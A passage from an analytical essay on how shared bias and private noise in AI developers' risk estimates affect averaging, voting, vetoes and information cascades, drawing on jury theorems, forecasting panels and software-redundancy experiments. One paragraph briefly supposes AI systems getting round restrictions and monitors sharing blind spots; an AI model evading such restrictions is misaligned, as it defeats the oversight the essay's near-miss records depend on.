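This proves that every such rule treats a dangerous system with an optimistic bias exactly as it treats a safer system without one.

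For example, suppose the acceptable risk is 1 percent and the true risk is 2.7 percent, which is higher by 1 in log-odds. A group with a shared bias of −1.5 in log-odds will then produce the same distribution of estimates as an unbiased group assessing a risk of 0.6 percent. If a rule correctly releases 95 percent of systems when an unbiased group assesses a true risk of 0.6 percent, it will wrongly release 95 percent of systems when the biased group assesses a true risk of 2.7 percent. A stricter rule would block more of the dangerous systems, but it would also block more of the acceptable ones.

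The family with the suitcase would likewise need a separate check, such as a second scale or an object whose weight they already know, to find the fault in their bathroom scale. Weighing the suitcase again on the same scale would not reveal it.

### What averaging gains

Averaging does remove private noise, and the formula for its error shows how much. Let *b* be the mean of the shared bias over many decisions. The expected squared error of the average of *N* estimates is

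$$b^2 + \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Only the last term shrinks as more developers join. With *b* = −0.5 and τ² = σ² = 0.5, the expected squared error is 1.25 for a single developer. It falls to 0.85 with five developers and approaches 0.75 as the number of developers grows.

If the mean bias is zero, one can express the same fact as an effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent estimates, each with the same total error, that would be as informative as the correlated ones at hand. Dividing a single developer's error variance by that of the average gives

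$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/N} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

which approaches 1/ρ as *N* grows. At ρ = 0.5 no number of developers is worth more than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for normally distributed errors and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

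The next table compares the chance of a wrong go-ahead under different rules, again for five developers with a margin of 1, a total error with a standard deviation of 1, and no mean bias.

| Who decides | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| One named developer | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Majority vote | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
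| Average estimate | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| *Effective number of judges* | 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1 |

As developers' errors become more correlated, unilateral action becomes safer and group decisions become riskier, until all the rules perform equally well at ρ = 1. Switching from unilateral action to averaging therefore reduces the risk by 57 percentage points when errors are independent, 31 points at ρ = 0.5 and 16 at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.8, nearly all of that benefit comes from making one decision instead of five, because the average is barely more accurate than the judgment of one developer chosen at random.

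Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual weaknesses reached about 94 percent. Established methods for weighting the judges closed at most 11 percent of such gaps, even when they had access to the correct answers. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for nine independent judges of similar quality.

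The effective number of judges, like ρ, does not reflect mean bias. Five developers who always underestimate risk by the same amount, but whose errors are otherwise independent, therefore count as five judges.

### When deference makes things worse

If shared optimism exceeds the margin, a developer holds back only when its private noise is pessimistic enough, and averaging removes most of that noise. With a margin of 1, a shared bias of −1.5 and private noise of σ = 0.5, a single developer wrongly proceeds with probability 0.84. Five developers who act on the average of their estimates wrongly proceed with probability 0.99.

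The baseline here is a single decider. Compared with a free-for-all among the same five developers, averaging can never cause more wrong go-aheads, because the average can fall below the limit only if at least one estimate does. In this example, the chance that at least one of the five would proceed alone is over 0.999. Deference therefore does damage when it replaces a rule stricter than a free-for-all. If each developer had held a veto, the chance of a wrong go-ahead would have been 0.42.

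Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse, because when any one party can block an initiative, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome. They mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution, and a Norse myth in which the god Baldr stays in the underworld because one giantess refuses to weep for him. Suppose that a system is acceptable by a margin of 1, with no shared bias and σ = 1. At least one of five developers would then veto it 58 percent of the time. Some people would accept that many mistaken vetoes to help prevent an irreversible catastrophe, but vetoes protect against private optimism and only partly against shared optimism, and at ρ = 1 five vetoes protect no better than one.

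### Juries that share their evidence

Political theorists have studied the same problem in the form of votes that are simply right or wrong. For such votes, Condorcet's jury theorem has the majority approach certainty as the group grows, provided that the voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half. Krishna Ladha's 1992 theorem, which Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate, allows for correlated votes and gives a minimum for the chance that a majority of *n* voters is right:

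$$P(\text{majority right}) \geq \frac{d^2}{v+d^2}.$$

Here *d* is *n* times the amount by which the voters' average accuracy exceeds one half, and *v* is the variance of the number of correct votes. That variance is the sum of the individual votes' variances plus twice the sum of the covariances of all pairs. Positive correlation between votes increases *v* and lowers the guarantee, and negative correlation does the opposite. If each voter is right 84 percent of the time, the guarantee approaches certainty for large independent groups, but it never exceeds 74 percent if every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.3.

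The guaranteed accuracy is often far below the true accuracy. For five independent voters of this quality, the guarantee is 81 percent, but the true figure is 97 percent. The guarantee uses only correlations between pairs, and groups with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often their majorities are right. In Kaniovski (2008), enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate beyond it.

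These results leave open what happens as the number of voters grows without bound. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that in earlier models, dependence between votes mostly slowed the majority's approach to certain correctness without preventing it. In their own model, dependence does prevent it. Jurors in a courtroom all see the same body of evidence, which may be misleading, for example because the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the scene. If an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors wrongly vote "not guilty", the observer should expect the eleventh to do the same, because the ten votes indicate that the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and List assume that each juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal interpreter would. They prove that as the jury grows,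 the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal interpreter approaches one, but the ideal interpreter is still wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. They conclude that voting reduces the noise in the jurors' interpretation of the evidence but not the noise in the evidence itself.

Even a unanimous verdict therefore gives limited assurance. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset and the evidence the jurors share points the right way nine times out of ten. A unanimous guilty verdict then makes guilt at most 90 percent probable, however many jurors there are, so a court that required 95 percent could never convict.

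*Odds Law* (2026) considers voters who are all influenced by a shared factor but otherwise vote independently. In a very large group, the chance that the majority is wrong equals the chance that the shared factor makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. For AI developers, the shared factor is the bias *B*, and each developer is more likely to be wrong than right when *B* is optimistic by more than the margin. With a margin of 1, a total error of standard deviation 1 and ρ = 0.5, this happens in 8 percent of decisions. Five developers who use their average are wrong in 10 percent, which is already close to the 8 percent limit for a very large group.

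The mathematical case for majority voting assumes that votes are independent and voters are competent, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, these assumptions are hardly ever justified together. Votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything the voters have in common, including their shared evidence. But that evidence could almost inevitably take some forms that would lead most voters to the wrong answer, and in those cases the competence assumption fails.

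### Cascades

Simultaneous voting keeps developers' private errors separate. If developers decide one after another, and each sensibly considers earlier decisions, one developer's error can influence the next. Economists call the result an information cascade, and *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) lists it among the main strands of research on voters who learn from one another.

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each developer runs one private test that gives the right answer with probability 0.75. The developers announce their verdicts in turn. The first follows its own test. The second does too, even if its test conflicts with the first verdict, because the evidence is then evenly balanced. If the first two call the system safe, the third knows that both their tests were favourable. Two favourable results outweigh one unfavourable result, so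 the third should call the system safe whatever its own test shows. The fourth developer learns nothing from that verdict, so it is in the same position as the third, as is every developer after it.

The first two tests are both right with probability 9/16 and both wrong with probability 1/16. If they disagree, the next two developers start afresh. A cascade is therefore wrong one time in ten, even if hundreds of developers join it. If fifteen developers voted simultaneously on the same tests, the majority would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

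In a wrong cascade, private noise misleads two developers and the rest follow them, so everyone makes the same error. The developers' tests were independent and no shared assumption misled anyone, yet someone who saw only the verdicts would find them almost perfectly correlated. Deference rules for AI developers should therefore require each developer to submit its estimate before seeing the others'. The imagined vote is especially vulnerable to cascades, because a developer that has to guess its rivals' views will look at what they have already done. Real companies may defer more or less than the model assumes. Experiments on social influence are relevant here because they study how people behave when they can see others' answers.

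### What else could reach the shared bias

The proof shows that *B* can't be found from the estimates, but a stricter limit still gives some protection against it. To reduce the chance of a wrong go-ahead by any of five independent developers from 58 percent to the 16 percent for a lone developer, each must lower its limit by 0.83. This also offsets up to 0.83 of shared optimism, even if no one knows whether there is any.

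A stricter limit prevents some wrong go-aheads but causes more wrong refusals, and it causes many more for each go-ahead prevented when developers share the same error. Consider a system that is acceptable by a margin of 1. If errors are independent, all five developers would wrongly refuse it in 0.01 percent of cases without the shift and 1.5 percent with it, which is a small drawback. If all error is shared, the shift cuts wrong go-aheads from 16 to 3 percent but raises wrong refusals from 16 to 43 percent.

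A developer could also start from a prior belief about the shared bias, *B*. Suppose it thinks that the true risk varies with variance 1 around some expected value, and *B* with variance 0.5 around zero. A large group of developers then produces an average estimate 1.5 below that expected value. Standard Bayesian reasoning attributes 1.0 of the difference to a lower true risk and 0.5 to shared optimism. If the developer had given *B* a variance of 1, it would have split the difference evenly. The proportions depend only on the prior, so further estimates from the same group would not change them. Allowing for shared bias is a good reason to trust a group less than its size suggests, but the developer can separate *B* from the true risk only by relying on its prior assumptions. Its decision is still a function of the estimates, so the proof still applies.

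Asking people a second question can recover a correct answer that a majority vote would miss. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked respondents for their own answer and a prediction of how others would answer. Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than predicted. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect most others to get it wrong, so "Harrisburg" does better than predicted and can win with a minority of the votes.

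Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, developed a related idea for numerical estimates. A simplified version shows how it could work for developers. Suppose that everyone reads the same report, which puts the risk at *R* + *c*, where *c* is the report's error. Each developer also runs a private test, which is noisy but right on average, and gives weight *w* to the report and 1 − *w* to its test. In a large group, the average estimate is *A* = *R* + *wc*, so the shared bias is *wc*. Now ask each developer to predict the group's average. It knows that the others read the same report, and its best guess about their tests is its own estimate. The average prediction is therefore *G* = *w*(*R* + *c*) + (1 − *w*)*A*, and a little algebra gives

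$$R = A + \frac{A-G}{1-w}.$$

If the true risk is 5 percent, the report errs by −2 in log-odds, and *w* = 0.5, then the average estimate is 1.9 percent and the average prediction is 1.2 percent, a gap of 0.5 in log-odds. Adding twice that gap to the average estimate, also in log-odds, gives the true risk of 5 percent.

The recovery works because each developer had some evidence that was free of the report's error. If the error also affected all the private tests, which is the worst case of *B*, everyone would expect the others to agree with them, *A* would equal *G*, and the second question would produce no correction. The method also requires honest answers, a reasonable estimate of *w*, and enough developers for both averages to be stable, so it suits five competing companies poorly.

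A wider electorate is another source of new information. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone competent to judge, or to everyone affected, mostly out of fairness and to avoid skewing the vote towards enthusiasts. Shared bias is a further reason to widen the vote, because *B* is by definition the error common to the developers, and outsiders who have learned from other evidence may not share it.

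### The objection from history

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection to the principle of conformity, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who acted against the opinion of their time. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among those people would have stopped him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov, and argues that a general norm of conformity would slow progress everywhere. It also argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that opponents of a dangerous action should argue from the specific harm.

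Bostrom and colleagues reply that the good cases of unilateral action may be more memorable, if successes were fewer than failures but more spectacular. They add that a wider electorate might have approved of some of the mavericks, including Ellsberg. They also argue that the curse could be real even if unilateral action has done more good than harm so far. If scholars of earlier centuries were far too deferential for other reasons, a tendency towards unilateral action would have moved them closer to the right amount of deference. That excess may since have disappeared, at least in science, which now honours those who are original and first.

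The last reply is the strongest, but if it is right, the principle's value depends on how timid people are in a given field, which nobody has measured for AI companies. Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether history is any guide. One argued that earlier inventions mostly changed when events happened, whereas some new ones could end human history. Another answered that people in every age could have said this about their own time. A third proposed that people form their opinions independently and act on the combined result ("Think unilaterally, act multilaterally"). This rule would also prevent cascades.

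Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, and most of his colleagues rejected the idea. Their error was largely shared, so a vote would have preserved it, as the proof implies. Correcting it took a lone dissenter with better evidence, who could at least act on it in his own wards. Unilateral action can therefore overcome shared caution, because only one person has to recognise the mistake and act, but it cannot overcome shared optimism in the same way. A developer that recognises that the others are too optimistic can withhold its own system, but the others will still release theirs. Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, could act on his doubts because the report had to pass through him. AI developers have no such position unless a law or an agreement gives someone the power to stop a release.

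## Why disagreement between developers does not reveal their shared bias

Averaging and voting help a lot if developers' errors are mostly private and very little if they are mostly shared, so anyone choosing a remedy needs to know how much of the error is shared. Disagreement is the easiest thing to observe, and wide disagreement shows that at least one developer is far off. If one developer puts the risk of a release at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent, at least one of them is wrong by 2.35 or more in log-odds, a factor of about ten in the odds. Close agreement is much less informative, because developers agree both when they are all right and when they all make the same mistake.

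### What the spread of estimates measures

Subtracting one developer's estimate from another's removes everything the two have in common:

$$r_i - r_j = (R + B + e_i) - (R + B + e_j) = e_i - e_j.$$

The spread of estimates on one question measures the private noise σ, and it would be the same whether the shared bias was zero or −3. Suppose five developers put a risk at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 percent. The standard deviation of these estimates is only 0.16 in log-odds. Their shared bias is close to zero if the true risk is 1 percent and about −1.65 if it is 5 percent, but the estimates are the same in both cases.

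Even when σ is known, the danger can still vary widely with the shared bias. If the safety margin is 1 and the spread implies σ = 0.5, the chance that at least one of five developers wrongly proceeds is 11 percent with no shared bias, 35 percent with a bias that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and 97 percent with a bias that is always −1.

Collecting estimates on more unresolved questions doesn't help. The group's average would vary from one system to the next, but the variance of those averages could reflect differences in the true risks, in the bias, or in both. Similarly, two companies' estimates may rise and fall together because the companies share errors or because both are tracking real differences in danger. The correlation ρ is between the companies' errors, which can't be computed without knowing the true risks.

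Disagreement could still be a rough warning sign if hard questions tended to produce both more private noise and more shared bias. Testing whether they do requires past questions with known answers.

### A small panel with known answers

When the true answers are known, simple arithmetic can separate shared bias from private noise. In this invented example, three forecasters answered the same four questions, and the table gives each error as the estimate minus the true answer.

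| Question | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Forecaster 3 | Average error | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −4 | −2 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The variance within each question is 1, so σ² = 1. The average errors estimate the shared bias on each question. Their mean is −1, which means that the forecasters underestimate by 1 on average. Their variance is 10/3, or 3.33, but part of this is private noise that an average over only three people has not removed. That part is σ²/3, or 0.33. Subtracting it gives

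$$\tau^2 = 3.33 - 0.33 = 3, \qquad \rho = \frac{3}{3+1} = 0.75.$$

Before the questions resolved, an observer could have seen only the within-question variance of 1. This variance was the same for question 3, where the group's average was off by 3, and question 4, where it was exactly right.

Four questions are far too few to support a conclusion. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 95 percent confidence interval for ρ runs from 0.22 to 0.98. The standard error of the mean bias is 0.91, so a mean of −1 could easily be due to chance. Adding forecasters would barely reduce this standard error, because they would all share the same four values of *B*. Reducing it to 0.25 would take 54 questions with three forecasters and 48 with an unlimited number.

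### Common shocks in economic forecasts

Economists have large panels of this kind, because professional forecasters predict growth and inflation every quarter and the government later publishes the figures. Davies and Lahiri (1995), in *A new framework for analyzing survey forecasts using three-dimensional panel data*, analysed forecasts from the Blue Chip Survey of business forecasters in the United States. They sorted the errors by who made the forecast, which year it was for, and how far ahead it was made. This let them separate errors due to unforeseeable shocks to the economy, which affect every forecaster, from "idiosyncratic" errors peculiar to one forecaster.

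Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, used the same split to ask when disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty. Their answer is an equation:

$$\text{uncertainty} = \text{disagreement} + \text{variance of the common shock}.$$

In the notation used here, that is σ² + τ². Disagreement can therefore serve as a proxy for uncertainty only if the common shock's variance is small or steady, which depends on how stable the economy is and how far ahead people forecast. Lahiri and Sheng found support for this in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey. To estimate the common shock's variance in advance, they favour models that predict the size of future shocks from the size of recent ones, which requires a long record of past shocks.

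A related identity holds for any group of estimates, whatever the distribution of errors. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, start from it:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (r_i - R)^2 = (\bar r - R)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

The average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their average, $\bar r$, plus their disagreement. Anyone can compute the disagreement on the day of the forecast, but must wait until *R* is known to compute the squared error of $\bar r$.

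Lahiri and colleagues applied the identity to the same survey for the 108 quarters from 1991 to 2017, with 90 to 100 forecasters. They measured errors against the first official figures. Nearly 70 percent of the possible forecasts were missing because forecasters join, leave and skip rounds, so the researchers filled the gaps statistically and repeated the exercise 100 times. The mean squared errors hardly changed. Squaring the errors they report gives the following split, in squared percentage points.

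| Quarters ahead | Inflation: common | Inflation: private | Common share | Output growth: common | Output growth: private | Common share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 51% | 1.97 | 0.73 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 66% | 3.02 | 0.67 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 67% | 3.66 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 67% | 4.22 | 0.83 | 83% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 66% | 4.43 | 0.74 | 86% |

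For output growth, the common error more than doubles as the forecast horizon lengthens from one quarter to five, while disagreement stays between 0.67 and 0.83. For inflation, disagreement falls from one quarter ahead to two, while the common error rises. Someone who judged the reliability of these forecasts by how closely the forecasters agreed would have missed most of the increase in error.

These shares should not be used as estimates of ρ for AI developers. The common part is a mean square around zero, so it includes any constant bias, which ρ leaves out. It also includes bad luck, since a recession that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong even if none of them reasoned badly. A developer's error does not include luck, because it is the difference between the developer's estimate and the true risk. If the true risk was 5 percent, an estimate of 5 percent had no error,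 even if disaster followed.

Lahiri and colleagues also analysed households' inflation forecasts from the University of Michigan's consumer survey, where the common share depended heavily on how many people were counted as one forecaster. When they pooled the respondents into 104 groups by age, sex and income, with about 13 people in each, the common share for 1979 to 2017 was 37 percent. With 24 groups of about 58 people, it was 68 percent. The share rose because larger groups average away more private noise, not because the respondents had become more alike. A company's official risk estimate also pools the views of many employees, so companies' errors should correlate more strongly than those of their individual employees.

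The share also rose over time, as the common error grew and the private error shrank. Among the 104 groups, it was 17 percent in the 1980s, 19 percent in the 1990s, 61 percent in the 2000s and 69 percent from 2010 to 2017. An error correlation measured for AI developers in one period could be well out of date a few years later.

### Bias, information and noise in geopolitical forecasts

Forecasts of political events resemble risk estimates more than growth figures do, because the forecaster gives a probability and the event then happens or doesn't, but they are harder to analyse. The statistician Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 70 percent chance of winning the 2016 election, and her defeat does not show whether 70 percent was too high. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, call it "arguably impossible" to separate bias from noise in forecasts of a single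 event. It becomes possible with forecasts of many events, and they built a model called BIN to do it.

A simple game shows the difference between bias, information and noise. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters must give the probability of two heads. Without further knowledge, the right answer is 25 percent. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time will say 36 percent, and this bias will make the forecast too high in every round. A forecaster who has seen the first toss will say 0 or 50 percent, depending on the result, and this variation is useful information. If the forecaster had instead seen an unrelated toss, the forecasts would vary just as much, but the variation would be noise because it would have no connection with the outcome.

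People may disagree because they know different things as well as because they make mistakes. The equation for a developer's estimate has no separate term for information, so missing a piece of evidence counts as an error. This is reasonable when the question is whether a release will go wrong, but it means that a large σ can come from private knowledge worth sharing as well as from carelessness.

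In the BIN model, an event happens if a hidden, normally distributed quantity is above zero, and each forecaster has an impression of that quantity. Bias is the difference between the average impression and the average of the quantity. Information is the covariance between the two, and noise is the remaining variance in the impressions. The scale is unbounded, like log-odds. Satopää and colleagues have to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because forecasters who knew about them would correct for them and then look like unbiased forecasters with less information.

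The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Satopää and colleagues selected yes-or-no questions that had been open for no more than 180 days, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. They reversed the wording where necessary so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and analysed the forecasts as they stood 30 days before the answer was known. The answer was "yes" about 19 percent of the time.

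On 140 questions, they compared untrained individuals with "superforecasters", the best 2 percent of each year, who worked in teams.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (positive = expects too much change) | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information (0 = none, 1 = perfect) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score (average squared error, 0 = perfect) | 0.19 | 0.08 |

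Across all comparisons, removing the noise would cut the ordinary forecasters' Brier score by about half. Removing the bias would cut it by about a quarter, and perfect information would remove the rest. Training in probability was meant to reduce bias but worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Working in teams reduced bias from 0.42 to 0.31 among trained forecasters. The organisers had warned the teams about groupthink and told them to take contrary arguments seriously, so this is some evidence that well-run discussion can remove part of an error that most members share.

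The model's bias is an average over all questions, and corresponds to the mean of *B*. Its noise is all variation unrelated to the outcome, which includes both private noise and any shared mistake that differs from question to question. If every forecaster misread the same news report about Serbia, their shared error would count as noise. These results therefore do not show that half of all error is private. Satopää and colleagues also estimate how strongly the forecasters' impressions move together, but they note that shared information can cause this as well as shared noise, so the estimate does not isolate τ². The results do show that a constant lean in one direction was a smaller problem than noise for these forecasters on these questions.

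The follow-up paper *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, gives limited evidence about how much of the noise in forecasts is private. It reports that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. Averaging can remove only private noise, so a good deal of the noise must have been private.

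### Testing whether experts err together

Engineers who assess rare accidents often have to rely on expert judgment, and Delft University of Technology has long checked its experts by including questions whose answers the analysts already know. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used these questions to test whether the experts in 28 panels erred independently. They recorded whether each expert's middle estimate for each question was above or below the truth. They then calculated how often each combination of "above" and "below" would occur if the experts were independent, and used simulations to check whether the observed frequencies differed from the expected ones by more than chance would allow.

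They could run the test on 26 panels, and rejected independence in 12. They remark that this may be weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But they also noticed that panels with more test questions were more likely to show dependence. Nine of the ten panels with more than twenty questions failed the test of independence, compared with three of the other sixteen. The most likely explanation is that a short list of questions cannot reveal dependence even where it exists, although the longer lists might also have come from fields where experts have more in common.

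One panel consisted of eight experts on how material released in a nuclear accident disperses. The average correlation between two experts' errors was 0.55. All eight experts underestimated the answer on eight of the 23 test questions. If each expert had underestimated just as often but independently of the others, this would have happened on fewer than one question on average. Every expert also underestimated the answer on more than half the questions. This shared tendency to underestimate is a mean bias, which the correlation of 0.55 does not include.

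The method records only the direction of an error, so an estimate that is slightly too low counts the same as one that is too low by a factor of a hundred. Kallen and Cooke suggest that more sensitive measures might find more dependence. If AI developers answered only ten test questions and showed no significant dependence, this would be very weak evidence that they err independently.

### What data would identify the mix for AI risk

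The most useful data would be a long list of resolved questions that the same developers had all answered separately and in advance. Almost no such data exist for catastrophic risk, partly because catastrophes are rare and partly because a yes-or-no outcome is weak evidence about a small probability. Suppose one person thinks each release carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and another thinks 5 percent. It would take 73 releases of comparable systems without a catastrophe to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. A single catastrophe would favour the higher figure by only 5 to 1, and the worst kind would leave no survivors to learn from it.

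A system that nobody releases produces no outcome, so the record would cover only systems that at least one developer had judged safe enough. Because of the winner's curse, the estimates behind those decisions would be too low on average even without shared bias. AI systems also change quickly. The BIN model assumes that the forecasters' bias and noise are the same for every question, which is more plausible for four years of world politics than for several generations of AI systems.

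Repeated judgments are easier to collect because they require no outcomes. A company could have the same team assess the same system twice, weeks apart and without access to its first answer, or have two of its teams assess it separately. If a team's two assessments typically differ by 0.7 in log-odds, the variance of its passing noise is half of 0.7 squared, or about 0.25. If σ² for the whole group of companies is 1, the other 0.75 comes from lasting differences between them. A company can reduce its passing noise by repeating its own assessment, but it needs outsiders to correct a lasting tendency to judge too high or too low. Neither variance provides any information about *B*.

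Records of near misses could supply more outcomes. Developers could predict how often a system will get round a restriction and have to be stopped, and compare their predictions with the count. This would work only if companies defined and reported such events in the same way. The records would also omit whatever the monitoring missed, so if all companies' monitoring tools had the same weakness, the records meant to reveal the companies' shared bias would contain that bias too. Someone would still have to assume how many near misses there are for each catastrophe.

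AI forecasting includes questions about capabilities, such as when a system will reach a certain score on a test, and many of these resolve within a year or two. Using them to learn about risk means assuming that developers' errors about danger have the same mix of shared bias and private noise as their errors about capabilities. Kallen and Cooke's approach relies on a similar assumption, but their test questions at least came from the same field as the questions of interest.

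To see how much depends on this assumption, suppose the risk of a release is the chance that the system is capable of causing a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that it would do so despite all safeguards. For small risks, log-odds are nearly the same as logarithms, so the errors in the two factors add up. Suppose the shared and private variances estimated from resolved questions are both 0.5 for the first factor, which gives ρ = 0.5. If errors about safeguards are independent of errors about capability and mostly shared, with a shared variance of 2 and a private variance of 0.5, then ρ for the whole risk estimate is 0.71. If they are mostly private, with a shared variance of 0.5 and a private variance of 2, it is 0.29. The mean bias is just as uncertain, because developers who are right on average about what their systems can do may still all trust their safeguards too much.

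## Experiments on whether separately made judgments and systems err together

Nobody can look up the true risk of a release, but researchers can set tasks with known answers, have participants work separately, and count how often they fail together. Such experiments can't measure ρ for AI developers, because they use other people and other tasks. But they do test an assumption behind much of the case for voting and averaging, that people or systems working separately make independent mistakes.

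### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers had a practical reason to test this assumption. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter selects the majority output. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and failures are independent, a given pair fails together on only one in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 already had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a pair to control traffic around Gothenburg. If the two Swedish programs disagreed, the signals turned red, so the danger was that both would make the same error.

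In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random cases. The sets differed so that the entrance test would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and checked the results against another program that had already been tested on several million.

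The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of cases. From each program's own failure rate one can calculate how often several would fail on the same case by chance:

$$P(\text{two or more fail}) = 1 - P_0 - P_1,$$

where $P_0$ is the chance that none fails and $P_1$ the chance that exactly one does. Independence predicts about 126 such cases in the million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations too many. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

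The table shows this result alongside two others derived from the published failure counts. The last row is for a hypothetical majority vote among three programs drawn at random from the 27.

| Cases per million in which… | If failures were independent | Actual count |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of the 27 programs fails | 18,800 | 16,500 |
| two or more fail together | 126 | 1,255 |
| the majority of a random trio fails | 1 | 37 |

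The programs show the same pattern as developers with correlated errors. Fewer cases had any failure than if the programs had failed independently, but voting also protected far less. An average program failed on 702 cases in a million, and a vote among three programs cut failures by a factor of 19, compared with more than 600 if failures had been independent.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The programmers shared gaps in their knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, though they had not copied from one another. In questionnaires, they also named much the same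 parts of the problem as the hardest.

Programs written in different states also failed together. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the California programs failed on all of them. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one joint failure. The correlation between these two programs' failures comes to 0.59, yet many other pairs never failed together. Since correlations ranged from about zero to 0.59 within a single experiment, with one task and one set of rules, it would be rash to apply any one of these numbers to a different task, let alone to judgments of catastrophic risk.

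### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured casual classroom work. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages. They removed 82 faults from those programs before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

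Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that a voter compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults are different and in unrelated parts of the code. The Los Angeles group had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Its specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. As for quality, Knight and Leveson's programs had failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates.

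The most useful evidence came from a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. The NASA result makes it hard to doubt that dependence exists, but the amount in professional work remains open because all these experiments used students and fairly small programs.

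Testing becomes much harder when failures must be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical systems require. Knight and Leveson needed a million cases to study programs that failed about once in 1,400. Developers have no comparable supply of cases for testing whether their safeguards would fail together in a catastrophe.

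### People who see each other's answers
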